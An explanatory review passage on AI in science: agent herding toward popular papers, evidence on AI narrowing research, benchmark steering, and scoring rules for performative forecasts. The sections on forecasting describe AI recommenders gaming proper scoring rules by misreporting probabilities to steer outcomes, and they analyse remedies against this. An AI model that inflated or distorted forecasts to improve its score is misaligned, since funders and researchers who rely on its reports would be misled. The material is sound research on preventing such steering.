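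This is strong evidence that displayed popularity changes the agents' choices, but it is ambiguous in the same way as the trial that found 70 against 30. Papers with and without a head start appeared on the same menu, so some of the 45.55 points may be attention that the other papers lost. Chupilkin therefore describes the figure as the advantage of a head start when half of the eligible papers receive one. A comparison with communities in which no paper had a head start would separate the gain from the loss. The first ten agents in each of the earlier communities, where every count began at zero, could serve as a rough comparison.

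### Would people respond the same way?

Chupilkin based the study on Music Lab, an experiment that Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. People chose songs by unfamiliar bands, and some could see how often earlier listeners in their own group had downloaded each song. In the groups that saw these counts, downloads were more unequal across songs, and it was harder to predict which songs would succeed. Later experiments with people, which Chupilkin cites, found that manipulated popularity could redirect choices. So it is reasonable to expect scientists to respond to popularity in the same direction as the agents.

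The effect may be a different size among scientists. The agents shared one model and one set of instructions, whereas scientists differ in training and taste. The agents also gave up nothing by reading a paper, and they had no careers to protect, which can be a reason for a scientist to avoid a crowded topic. Their independent choices correlated only weakly with the papers' citations (0.288) and hardly at all with downloads (0.044), which suggests that they weren't choosing as economists do. Choosing a paper to read is also very different from choosing what to work on for three years.

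The findings apply more directly to research systems whose agents search the literature and share their selections with one another. If each agent sees what the others have picked, the system may examine fewer papers than would be expected from the number of agents.

### Is AI making research narrower?

Researchers studying real scientists have had to rely on the published record. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* published in 2026, covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model identified 310,957 of them, or 0.75%, as using AI, mostly machine learning methods such as neural networks.

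Another model converted each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, with papers on similar subjects close together. Hao and colleagues then measured the "knowledge extent" of a set of papers:

$$KE = \max_i \lVert p_i - c \rVert$$

Hao and colleagues measured the extent of a set of papers as the distance from its centre, $c$, to the paper furthest from it, $p_i$. They repeatedly sampled 1,000 papers that used AI and 1,000 that didn't, and the median extent was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. This measure depends on a single outlying paper in each sample, but the AI papers were also more concentrated by a second measure, based on how evenly the papers were spread. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues interpret this as many researchers working on the same popular problems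 without engaging with each other.

These findings are associations, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully identify cause and effect. AI was more common in topics with plentiful data, so the amount of data may have determined both where people used AI and how varied their work was. The narrowing persisted when the researchers compared topics with similar amounts of data, so the amount of data is less likely to be the full explanation.

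A narrower set of AI papers also doesn't necessarily make science narrower, because adding papers to the literature doesn't remove any others. Science loses breadth only if the people who wrote the AI papers would otherwise have written something more varied, and comparing AI papers with other papers can't establish that. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) examined 227 million works and likewise found AI-based research concentrated in fewer topics, but it has the same limitation.

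Studies that follow whole fields over time come closer to answering the question, but they disagree. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the vocabulary of 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. Topic diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the decline began long before ChatGPT and seems to have slowed slightly since 2021. An apparent drop in the health and life sciences after 2022 mostly disappeared once they removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licences and authors' contributions.

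Bao and colleagues, whose survey asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses, also analysed 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science. They report that language models first expanded the range of medical research and then contracted it. But a change after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 may have had other causes, especially in medicine, where a surge in COVID-19 research was receding. Bekkerman and colleagues' flat lines don't show that language models had no effect either, because many papers from 2023 and 2024 report projects that began before the models were in wide use.

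### What the agents propose

Tang and Yang, in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, examined the suggestions themselves. They ran combinations of five agent frameworks and five language models on small sets of related papers and collected 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas. The average distance between two ideas in the same area was 7.5% smaller than between two human papers (0.554 compared with 0.599). The ideas were also closer to the agents' starting papers (0.322) than later human papers citing those starting papers were (0.410). About 90% of the ideas contained a method that was new relative to the starting papers, but only 10.5% contained a new question.

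The agents worked from known papers under controlled conditions, so this is good evidence about what they produce, though some of the similarity may be in the writing rather than the ideas. It isn't evidence of what happens to a field when scientists read the ideas, because the scientists might reject the repetitive ones or develop an ordinary suggestion into an unusual project. The simulated year of AI research by Ajith and colleagues was also less varied than the real one, and it also left people out.

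### Could more research make up for narrower research?

Hao and colleagues compared equal numbers of papers, but scientists who used AI published about three times as many as those who didn't. The extra papers could easily outweigh a 4.63% loss in range. In a hypothetical field with 200 possible topics, where each paper's topic is picked at random, 100 papers written without AI would cover about 79 topics. If scientists using AI wrote 300 papers but kept to 190 of those topics, they would cover about 151.

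The threefold difference probably overstates what AI contributes, because productive scientists may be more likely to adopt it. When Hao and colleagues matched scientists by their output in the first three years of their careers, those who adopted AI in the third year were publishing only 9.61% more than their matches by the tenth. But even 110 papers across 190 topics would cover about 84 of them, slightly more than the original 79.

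The argument fails in a crowded field. If scientists already write 1,000 papers without AI, they cover nearly all 200 topics. If AI triples their output but confines it to 190 topics, the other ten go uncovered however many papers they write. Those ten topics are foreclosed in Khosrowi's sense. They would also be lost in a field with fewer papers, but there the total number of topics covered would rise and hide the loss. Evaluators should therefore report which kinds of topic lost researchers as well as how many topics received some attention.

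Narrowness may also be a fault that developers can correct in particular systems. Bao and colleagues found that models trained to reason before answering proposed a wider range of hypotheses than other models. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research adopting AI tended to be more novel and more cited, depending on how it used AI. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises models by Gans in which moderately capable AI encourages incremental work and only sufficiently capable AI leads scientists towards more novel research. Newer AI models aren't necessarily more varied, though. GPT-5.4 had the largest shortfall in breadth of the five models in Tang and Yang's comparison.

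A developer could aim for variety by giving researchers different lists or by favouring neglected directions, as Sourati and Evans's system can. But scientists prefer ideas like their own, so varied recommendations may lead to much less varied projects. A trial could test this by giving some fields the ordinary list, some a more varied one and some no list. Chupilkin proposes a similar experiment for AI agents, comparing showing them popular papers with recommending underexplored ones.

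It is also unclear how much breadth is worth. Across 252 subfields, Hao and colleagues found almost no correlation between a subfield's breadth and its papers' citations or their tendency to displace earlier work. They take this as a sign that diversity does no harm, but they found no benefit either. Citations may be the wrong measure, since a topic can be valuable precisely because nobody has built on it yet.

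### Steering through benchmarks

An AI system can redirect a field without recommending anything. Spelda and Stritecky (2026) argue in *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science* that this happens through benchmarks, which are meant to measure what models can do for science but which developers also use to improve the models. When scientists contribute problems to a benchmark, developers work on them, and the models get better in the areas the problems cover. Research in those areas then speeds up, while fields without an influential benchmark get less help from the models.

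*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) describes a precedent in AI research, where benchmarks gave the field clear signs of progress and helped it absorb new talent quickly, but discouraged exploration beyond making models larger. It also points out that this narrow approach was strikingly successful, which challenges the assumption that progress depends on variety.

Spelda and Stritecky conclude that reviewers of a proposed benchmark should consider how it will steer model development as well as whether its problems are valid. They advise favouring benchmarks on which a model's score is hard to predict from its scores on existing ones. If ten models finish in almost the same order on a new chemistry test as on an old physics test, the new test gives developers little reason to improve anything different. Validity still has to come first, because a test with random errors in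 its answer key would also produce unpredictable scores.

Their argument is philosophical, and measuring the effect would be difficult. A trial that hides some recommendations within a field would miss it, since a better model helps with the hidden directions too. If reviewers had approved benchmarks for a dozen fields, they could publish them in random order, a few each year, and track how research in each field changed. But a model that improves at chemistry may also improve at biology, so a published benchmark could also affect fields whose benchmarks have not yet been published.

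## How can a forecaster be rewarded for accuracy and not for steering?

A proper scoring rule is a reward for forecasts under which a forecaster does best by reporting honestly. The Brier score, used as a penalty, is an example. If researchers will pursue a direction with probability $q$ and the forecaster reports $p$, the expected squared error is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The term $(p-q)^2$ is the forecaster's error. The term $q(1-q)$ is the event's unpredictability, which is largest when the chance is 50% and zero when the event is certain or impossible. If the forecast has no effect on $q$, the forecaster can't change the second term, so the penalty is lowest when they report $p = q$.

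In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij trace an explicit statement of this condition to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, who assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying could influence the event. Most later work on scoring rules makes the same assumption.

System A, the invented recommender, violates it. When System A publishes a forecast of $p$, researchers pursue the direction with probability $0.35 + 0.5p$, so the forecaster can lower the penalty by making the event more predictable:

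| Published forecast | Chance after publication | Forecaster's error | Unpredictability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55% | 0.0225 | 0.2475 | 0.27 |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 85% | 0.0225 | 0.1275 | 0.15 |

Raising the forecast from 70% to 100% adds 0.0225 of error but removes 0.0825 of unpredictability, so 100% scores best even though it is 15 percentage points too high.

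Other proper scoring rules have the same fault to different degrees. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a forecaster who says 100% and is wrong scores minus infinity. Under this rule, System A maximizes its expected score by reporting about 90%, which leads to a true chance of about 80%.

### Models that nobody pays

A paid forecaster could do this arithmetic and exaggerate on purpose. A model isn't paid, but a developer who keeps whichever version has the best Brier score in deployment will select for the same exaggeration.

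Ordinary retraining is safer in this respect, since it takes System A to the self-consistent 70%. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which a model could nevertheless come to steer:

- it searches through possible predictions and picks the one with the best expected score;
- something other than the training step selects among models, such as competition between companies;
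- it learns from historical data to get good scores, and after release it can tell that its predictions affect them;
- developers build it by a method that doesn't rely on gradient updates (small adjustments that reduce its error).

Most of these depend on a model that can represent its own influence, and there seems to be no evidence that any research recommender does. Selecting between versions, which developers do all the time, doesn't require this ability.

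### How far the best report can be from the truth

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, worked out how large the distortion can be. Every proper rule for a yes-or-no event corresponds to a convex function $G$, where $G(p)$ is the expected score of an honest forecaster when the chance is $p$. If $g$ is the response function and the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies

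$$p - g(p) = g'(p)\,\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}$$

The left side is the overstatement. On the right, $g'(p)$ is how strongly researchers respond to a small change in the forecast, and the fraction is the slope of $G$ divided by its curvature.

For the Brier score, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, the fraction is $p - 0.5$, so the error is at most half the strength of the response. For System A, that limit is 25 points, and the actual error is 15. If the self-consistent forecast were just above 50% instead of 70%, the best report would still be 100%, but the true chance would be about 75%, and the error would almost reach the limit.

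The incentive to misreport is much weaker when forecasts have little influence. If researchers responded a fifth as strongly and the self-consistent forecast remained 70%, the best-scoring report would be 72.5% and the true chance 70.25%. But the incentive rarely disappears. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when the response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring report is almost never self-consistent, unless it is 0% or 100%.

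They also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated linear responses. The average distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities was 0.10, roughly equivalent to moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. Because the responses were arbitrary, this figure is weak evidence of how researchers would respond.

### A repair that works for two outcomes

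The formula implies that an evaluator can reduce the overstatement by choosing a $G$ whose slope is small compared with its curvature everywhere. If the slope is $e^{Kp}$, the ratio of slope to curvature is $1/K$, so a large enough $K$ makes the overstatement arbitrarily small. The evaluator has to know an upper limit on how strongly people respond, but not the response function itself.

The drawback is that the rule penalizes some errors far more heavily than others. To keep the error within five points for a response as strong as System A's, $K$ has to be 10, and the rule then penalizes a small misreport about five times as heavily near 67% as near 50%. To keep it within one point, $K$ has to be 50, and the ratio rises to about 4,000. Training on this rule would teach a model little about directions with a chance near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee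 has this defect, and that the ratio grows exponentially as the tolerated error shrinks.

The repair also does not remove the reward for steering. In the earlier example with self-consistent forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90%, a forecaster scored by this rule would be nearly honest but still prefer to publish 90%, because the score rises with the chance of the event.

No such repair exists when there are three or more possible outcomes, for example that nobody pursues a direction, that somebody pursues it and fails, or that somebody succeeds. When the forecast has a weak influence on the outcome, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an error below a limit proportional to the strength of that influence.

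### Taking unpredictability out of the score

Since the trouble comes from the term $q(1-q)$, an evaluator could try to remove it. Boeken and colleagues propose estimating the forecaster's own error directly. If $n$ directions all have the forecast $f$, and researchers pursue a share $\hat{p}$ of them, the penalty is

$$(\hat{p} - f)^2 - \frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n-1}$$

The second term corrects for chance variation in $\hat{p}$, so the penalty is right on average for any $n$ above 1. If System A publishes 100% for each of 100 directions and researchers pursue 85, the penalty is about 0.021. If it publishes 70% and researchers pursue 70, the penalty is about −0.002, so the self-consistent forecast now has the lower penalty.

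This method can't score a single forecast about a single direction, because it needs groups of similar directions with the same forecast and independent outcomes. It gives every self-consistent forecast the same expected penalty of zero, so in the example with 10%, 50% and 90%, the forecaster has no reason to steer researchers towards any of the three. One of them will still come about, for reasons unrelated to which is best.

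*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes audits instead. Forecasters receive a fixed fee and risk a fine, and the expected fine grows with the distance between their report and the true chance. Only the fine depends on the report, so forecasters do best by reporting honestly. If they are still paid by the Brier score, the audit only reduces the exaggeration. Suppose the auditor treats 70% as the truth for System A and the expected fine equals the squared distance from it. The best report under the Brier score is then 80%. A fine ten times as large lowers it to 71%, but no finite fine lowers it to 70%.

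Chan acknowledges that an auditor who knows the true chance has little need of a forecaster. It is also unclear what it would mean to fine an algorithm. Chan counts any departure from the chance before publication as manipulation. In the model where the chance drifts towards the forecast, the chance before publication is also the self-consistent forecast. For System A, however, the chance before publication is 40% and the self-consistent forecast is 70%, so an auditor would have to decide which of them is the true chance that an honest forecaster should report.

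### Forecasts that depend on a decision

Some of these difficulties disappear if the forecaster predicts what will happen under each possible decision. In the earlier example, a funding panel supports every direction with a forecast below 50%, and support raises the chance of pursuit from 20% to 80%. No single published forecast could be right, but a forecaster can say "80% if the panel supports this direction and 20% if it doesn't", and both statements are true whatever the panel does.

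Boeken and colleagues call such a target "forecast-invariant". This requires the forecast to affect the outcome only through the decision. If researchers also read the forecast and change their plans, conditioning on the panel's decision isn't enough. The basic model also requires that nothing else influence both the decision and the outcome, which is doubtful when a panel picks the applicants it thinks are strongest.

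Even if both conditions hold, ordinary scoring creates a new incentive to mislead. Chen, Kash and colleagues explain in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that an evaluator can check only the forecast for the chosen option, because the other options were never tried.

Suppose a funder can support one of two projects and picks the one with the higher forecast. A catalyst project has a 60% chance of success if funded, and a battery project has a 10% chance. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, the funder picks the catalyst and the forecast's expected squared error is 0.24. If the forecaster instead reports 5% for the catalyst and 10% for the battery, the funder picks the battery and the expected error falls to 0.09. The false 5% forecast is never tested because the catalyst project isn't funded. The forecaster therefore gets a better expected score by reducing the funder's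 chance of success from 60% to 10%.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decision maker always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can give a single forecaster reliable incentives to be honest.

### Giving every option a chance

The remedy in decision markets is to choose every option with some positive probability and to divide the score by the probability of the option chosen. Suppose the funder picks the project with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. For an honest forecaster, the expected penalty is

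$$0.9 \times \frac{0.24}{0.9} + 0.1 \times \frac{0.09}{0.1} = 0.33$$

The probabilities cancel, so each forecast contributes its full expected error no matter how likely its project is to be funded. The forecaster therefore gains nothing by changing the funder's choice.

| Report | Project usually funded | Expected penalty without reweighting | Expected penalty with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
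| Catalyst 60%, battery 10% | Catalyst | 0.225 | 0.33 |
| Catalyst 5%, battery 10% | Battery | 0.135 | 0.63 |

Without reweighting, the forecaster still scores better by reporting dishonestly, because the funder checks the false forecast only one time in ten. So random choice is not enough by itself, as Boeken and colleagues prove for a wide class of scoring rules.

Rewarding honesty this way lowers the funder's chance of success from 60% to 55%, because the funder sometimes funds the battery project. It also makes the forecaster's payments erratic. If the battery project is drawn and succeeds, the honest forecaster's penalty is $0.81/0.1 = 8.1$, compared with 0.4 if the catalyst is funded and fails. Lowering the probability of funding the battery to 1% would keep the funder's chance of success closer to 60% but make the 8.1 penalty ten times larger.

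Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a really bad option if it is chosen at random, and may not know the exact probabilities of their choices. A funder can handle these problems better than most, since it can draw the winner by computer and remove dangerous projects before asking for forecasts.

Another option is to pay the forecaster for good results. Boeken and colleagues show how to combine this with a reward for accuracy. For example, the funder might pay 1 unit for a success plus an accuracy bonus of 0.4 × (1 − squared error). The honest forecaster then expects about 0.90 and the dishonest one about 0.46. The bonus has to be small compared with the gap between the best project and the others, so the funder must know roughly how large that gap is in advance. The funder also has to put a value on each possible result. If it counts publications as successes, the forecaster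 will help it choose projects that produce publications.

### A market that chose which studies to repeat

Science has at least one real test of these ideas. *Predicting replicability* describes earlier replication projects in which researchers bet on whether repeated experiments would match the original results. A contract paid one token if the finding replicated and nothing if it didn't, so its price could serve as a forecast. The list of studies to repeat was fixed, so the prices did not affect which ones were repeated.

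Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, let the prices decide. They took 41 social science experiments from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, all of which had recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The market worked as follows:

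1. **Trade.** Each of 162 researchers received tokens worth $50 and could bet for or against each study. Every price started at 50%, and spending about ten tokens on a study moved its price to about 55%.
2. **Select.** After two weeks, the experimenters chose the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two at random from the other 17.
3. **Repeat.** They ran the 26 experiments again with an average of 1,018 participants, 3.5 times as many as in the originals. A replication counted as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction.
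4. **Pay.** Only bets on the 26 repeated studies paid out, scaled up by the inverse of each study's chance of selection.

Each of the middle 17 studies had a 2 in 17 chance of being picked at random, so by this rule a bet on one of them would count 8.5 times. Without the random picks, traders would have had no reason to bet on a study they expected to finish in the middle.

Ten of the 12 studies with the highest prices replicated (83%), as did four of the 12 with the lowest (33%). Both randomly picked studies failed to replicate. The prices had implied similar average rates of 87% and 30%, but with only 12 studies in each group, the 95% confidence intervals for the observed rates are wide, at 52% to 98% and 10% to 65%. Holzmeister and colleagues, who had set a strict standard of evidence, describe the link between prices and outcomes as "suggestive".

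The result also depends on how replication is defined. By another measure, a replication fails if its effect differs significantly from the original. Six of the 12 high-priced studies failed by that measure, compared with only three of the low-priced ones. However, the traders were not betting on that measure, and small, imprecise original studies tend to pass it more easily.

A simple survey of the same researchers did nearly as well as the market. Its Brier score was 0.202, compared with 0.188 for the market, and the difference could be due to chance. Respondents received no payment for accuracy. A funder with a modest budget might reasonably use a survey instead of a market.

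The study is a better test of selection than of honesty because it had no comparison market without random picks or scaled payments, so we can't tell whether these made the traders more truthful. The prices determined which experiments were repeated but could hardly affect whether an effect appeared in a new group of participants. A market for deciding which research directions to fund would be harder to run, because traders might wait years for their money and could influence the outcome by joining or avoiding a project.

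### Paying only for hidden forecasts

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed the counterfactual oracle, a design for AI systems that only answer questions ("oracles"). On a small random share of occasions, a mechanism hides the system's answer from everyone until the outcome is known. The system gets a score only on those occasions, so it has to predict what Oesterheld and colleagues call "counterfactual worlds", which it cannot influence.

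If System A's developer hides 10% of its forecasts, the expected penalty for each direction is

$$0.1 \times \big[(p - 0.4)^2 + 0.24\big]$$

The hidden forecasts work like the sealed forecasts in a randomised trial, except that here they are also the only source of reward. How people respond to a published forecast therefore no longer affects the system's score, so its best report is 40%, the chance that the direction is pursued if the forecast stays hidden. The draw that decides whether to publish has to come after the forecast, because a system that knew its answer would be published would have no incentive to get it right.

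This is the cleanest way to reward a forecaster for predicting what would happen if its forecast were not published, but the forecasts it does publish will be wrong about what happens afterward. When System A publishes a forecast of 40%, researchers pursue 55% of the directions. Anyone who wants to know what will happen after publication needs another forecast, and a funder who wants to know what its money would achieve needs one conditional on funding.

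The design also discards most of the evidence. Only about 100 of 1,000 directions produce a score, and hiding more directions leaves fewer for people to use, as with a holdout set.

Interference also creates a loophole. Suppose System A forecasts results for two similar catalysts, and the draw hides only one of the forecasts. A high published forecast for one catalyst could pull researchers away from the other, making a low hidden forecast come true. Hiding whole clusters of related directions would limit this, as it does in a trial.

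### Paying forecasters to beat each other

Hudson keeps every forecast public and changes the payment. Each forecaster receives its own score minus the average score of its rivals:

$$S_i = s_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s_j$$

Here $s_i$ is forecaster $i$'s score under an ordinary proper rule and $n$ is the number of forecasters. The payments always add up to zero. Making an event more predictable raises everyone's score equally, so it doesn't increase any forecaster's payment.

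Suppose two recommenders publish forecasts for one of System A's directions, and researchers respond to the average. If both forecast 100%, they tie. If one lowers its forecast to 90%, the average becomes 95% and the true chance 82.5%. Its forecast is then 7.5 points too high and its rival's is 17.5 points too high, so it wins. If both forecast 70%, neither can gain by changing its forecast.

Hudson's main result concerns forecasts conditional on a decision. In the catalyst and battery example, there are now two forecasters, and the funder uses the more favourable forecast for each project. If both forecasters give the catalyst 5%, the funder picks the battery and they tie. But either could switch to an honest 60%, which would get the catalyst funded and beat the rival by $(0.60 - 0.05)^2 \approx 0.30$. A forecaster who exaggerated the battery's chances to 90% would get it funded and lose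 to an honest rival by 0.64.

The general theorem shows that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can do better by changing only their own report, the decision maker chooses the best option and every forecaster reports honestly on it. Hudson also proves that among rules that treat options, outcomes and forecasters symmetrically, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. Unlike reweighting, this approach doesn't require the decision maker to choose bad options at random. But forecasters have only weak incentives to be accurate about unchosen options, unless the decision maker randomises among the acceptable ones.

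The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose the second forecaster reports honestly but wrongly believes that the battery has a 45% chance, and the funder averages the two forecasts. The first forecaster could report 0% for the catalyst and 16% for the battery. The averages would then be 30% for the catalyst and 30.5% for the battery, so the funder would pick the battery and the first forecaster would win by about 0.12. If both had reported honestly, the funder would have picked the catalyst and the forecasters would have tied. A forecaster with better information can still gain by steering the decision towards the subject on which its rival is most mistaken.

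Zero-sum payment also doesn't correct mistakes that forecasters share. If two recommenders learned from the same papers and both give the catalyst a 5% chance, neither loses anything when the funder rejects it. Human forecasters would also need a separate fee, since each expects to earn nothing in equilibrium.

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. The training deliberately let the networks account for how their predictions affected the decision. Networks trained on an ordinary score became most accurate about the actions the simulated user took but less accurate across all actions, and the user's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy rose and the user's results kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced steering in networks that had already learned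 to steer. It worked best when each network competed against a slightly different version of itself. This difference made their predictions disagree, so the result is mild evidence that the method can tolerate some differences in information. Hudson suggests experiments with real-world data as a next step.
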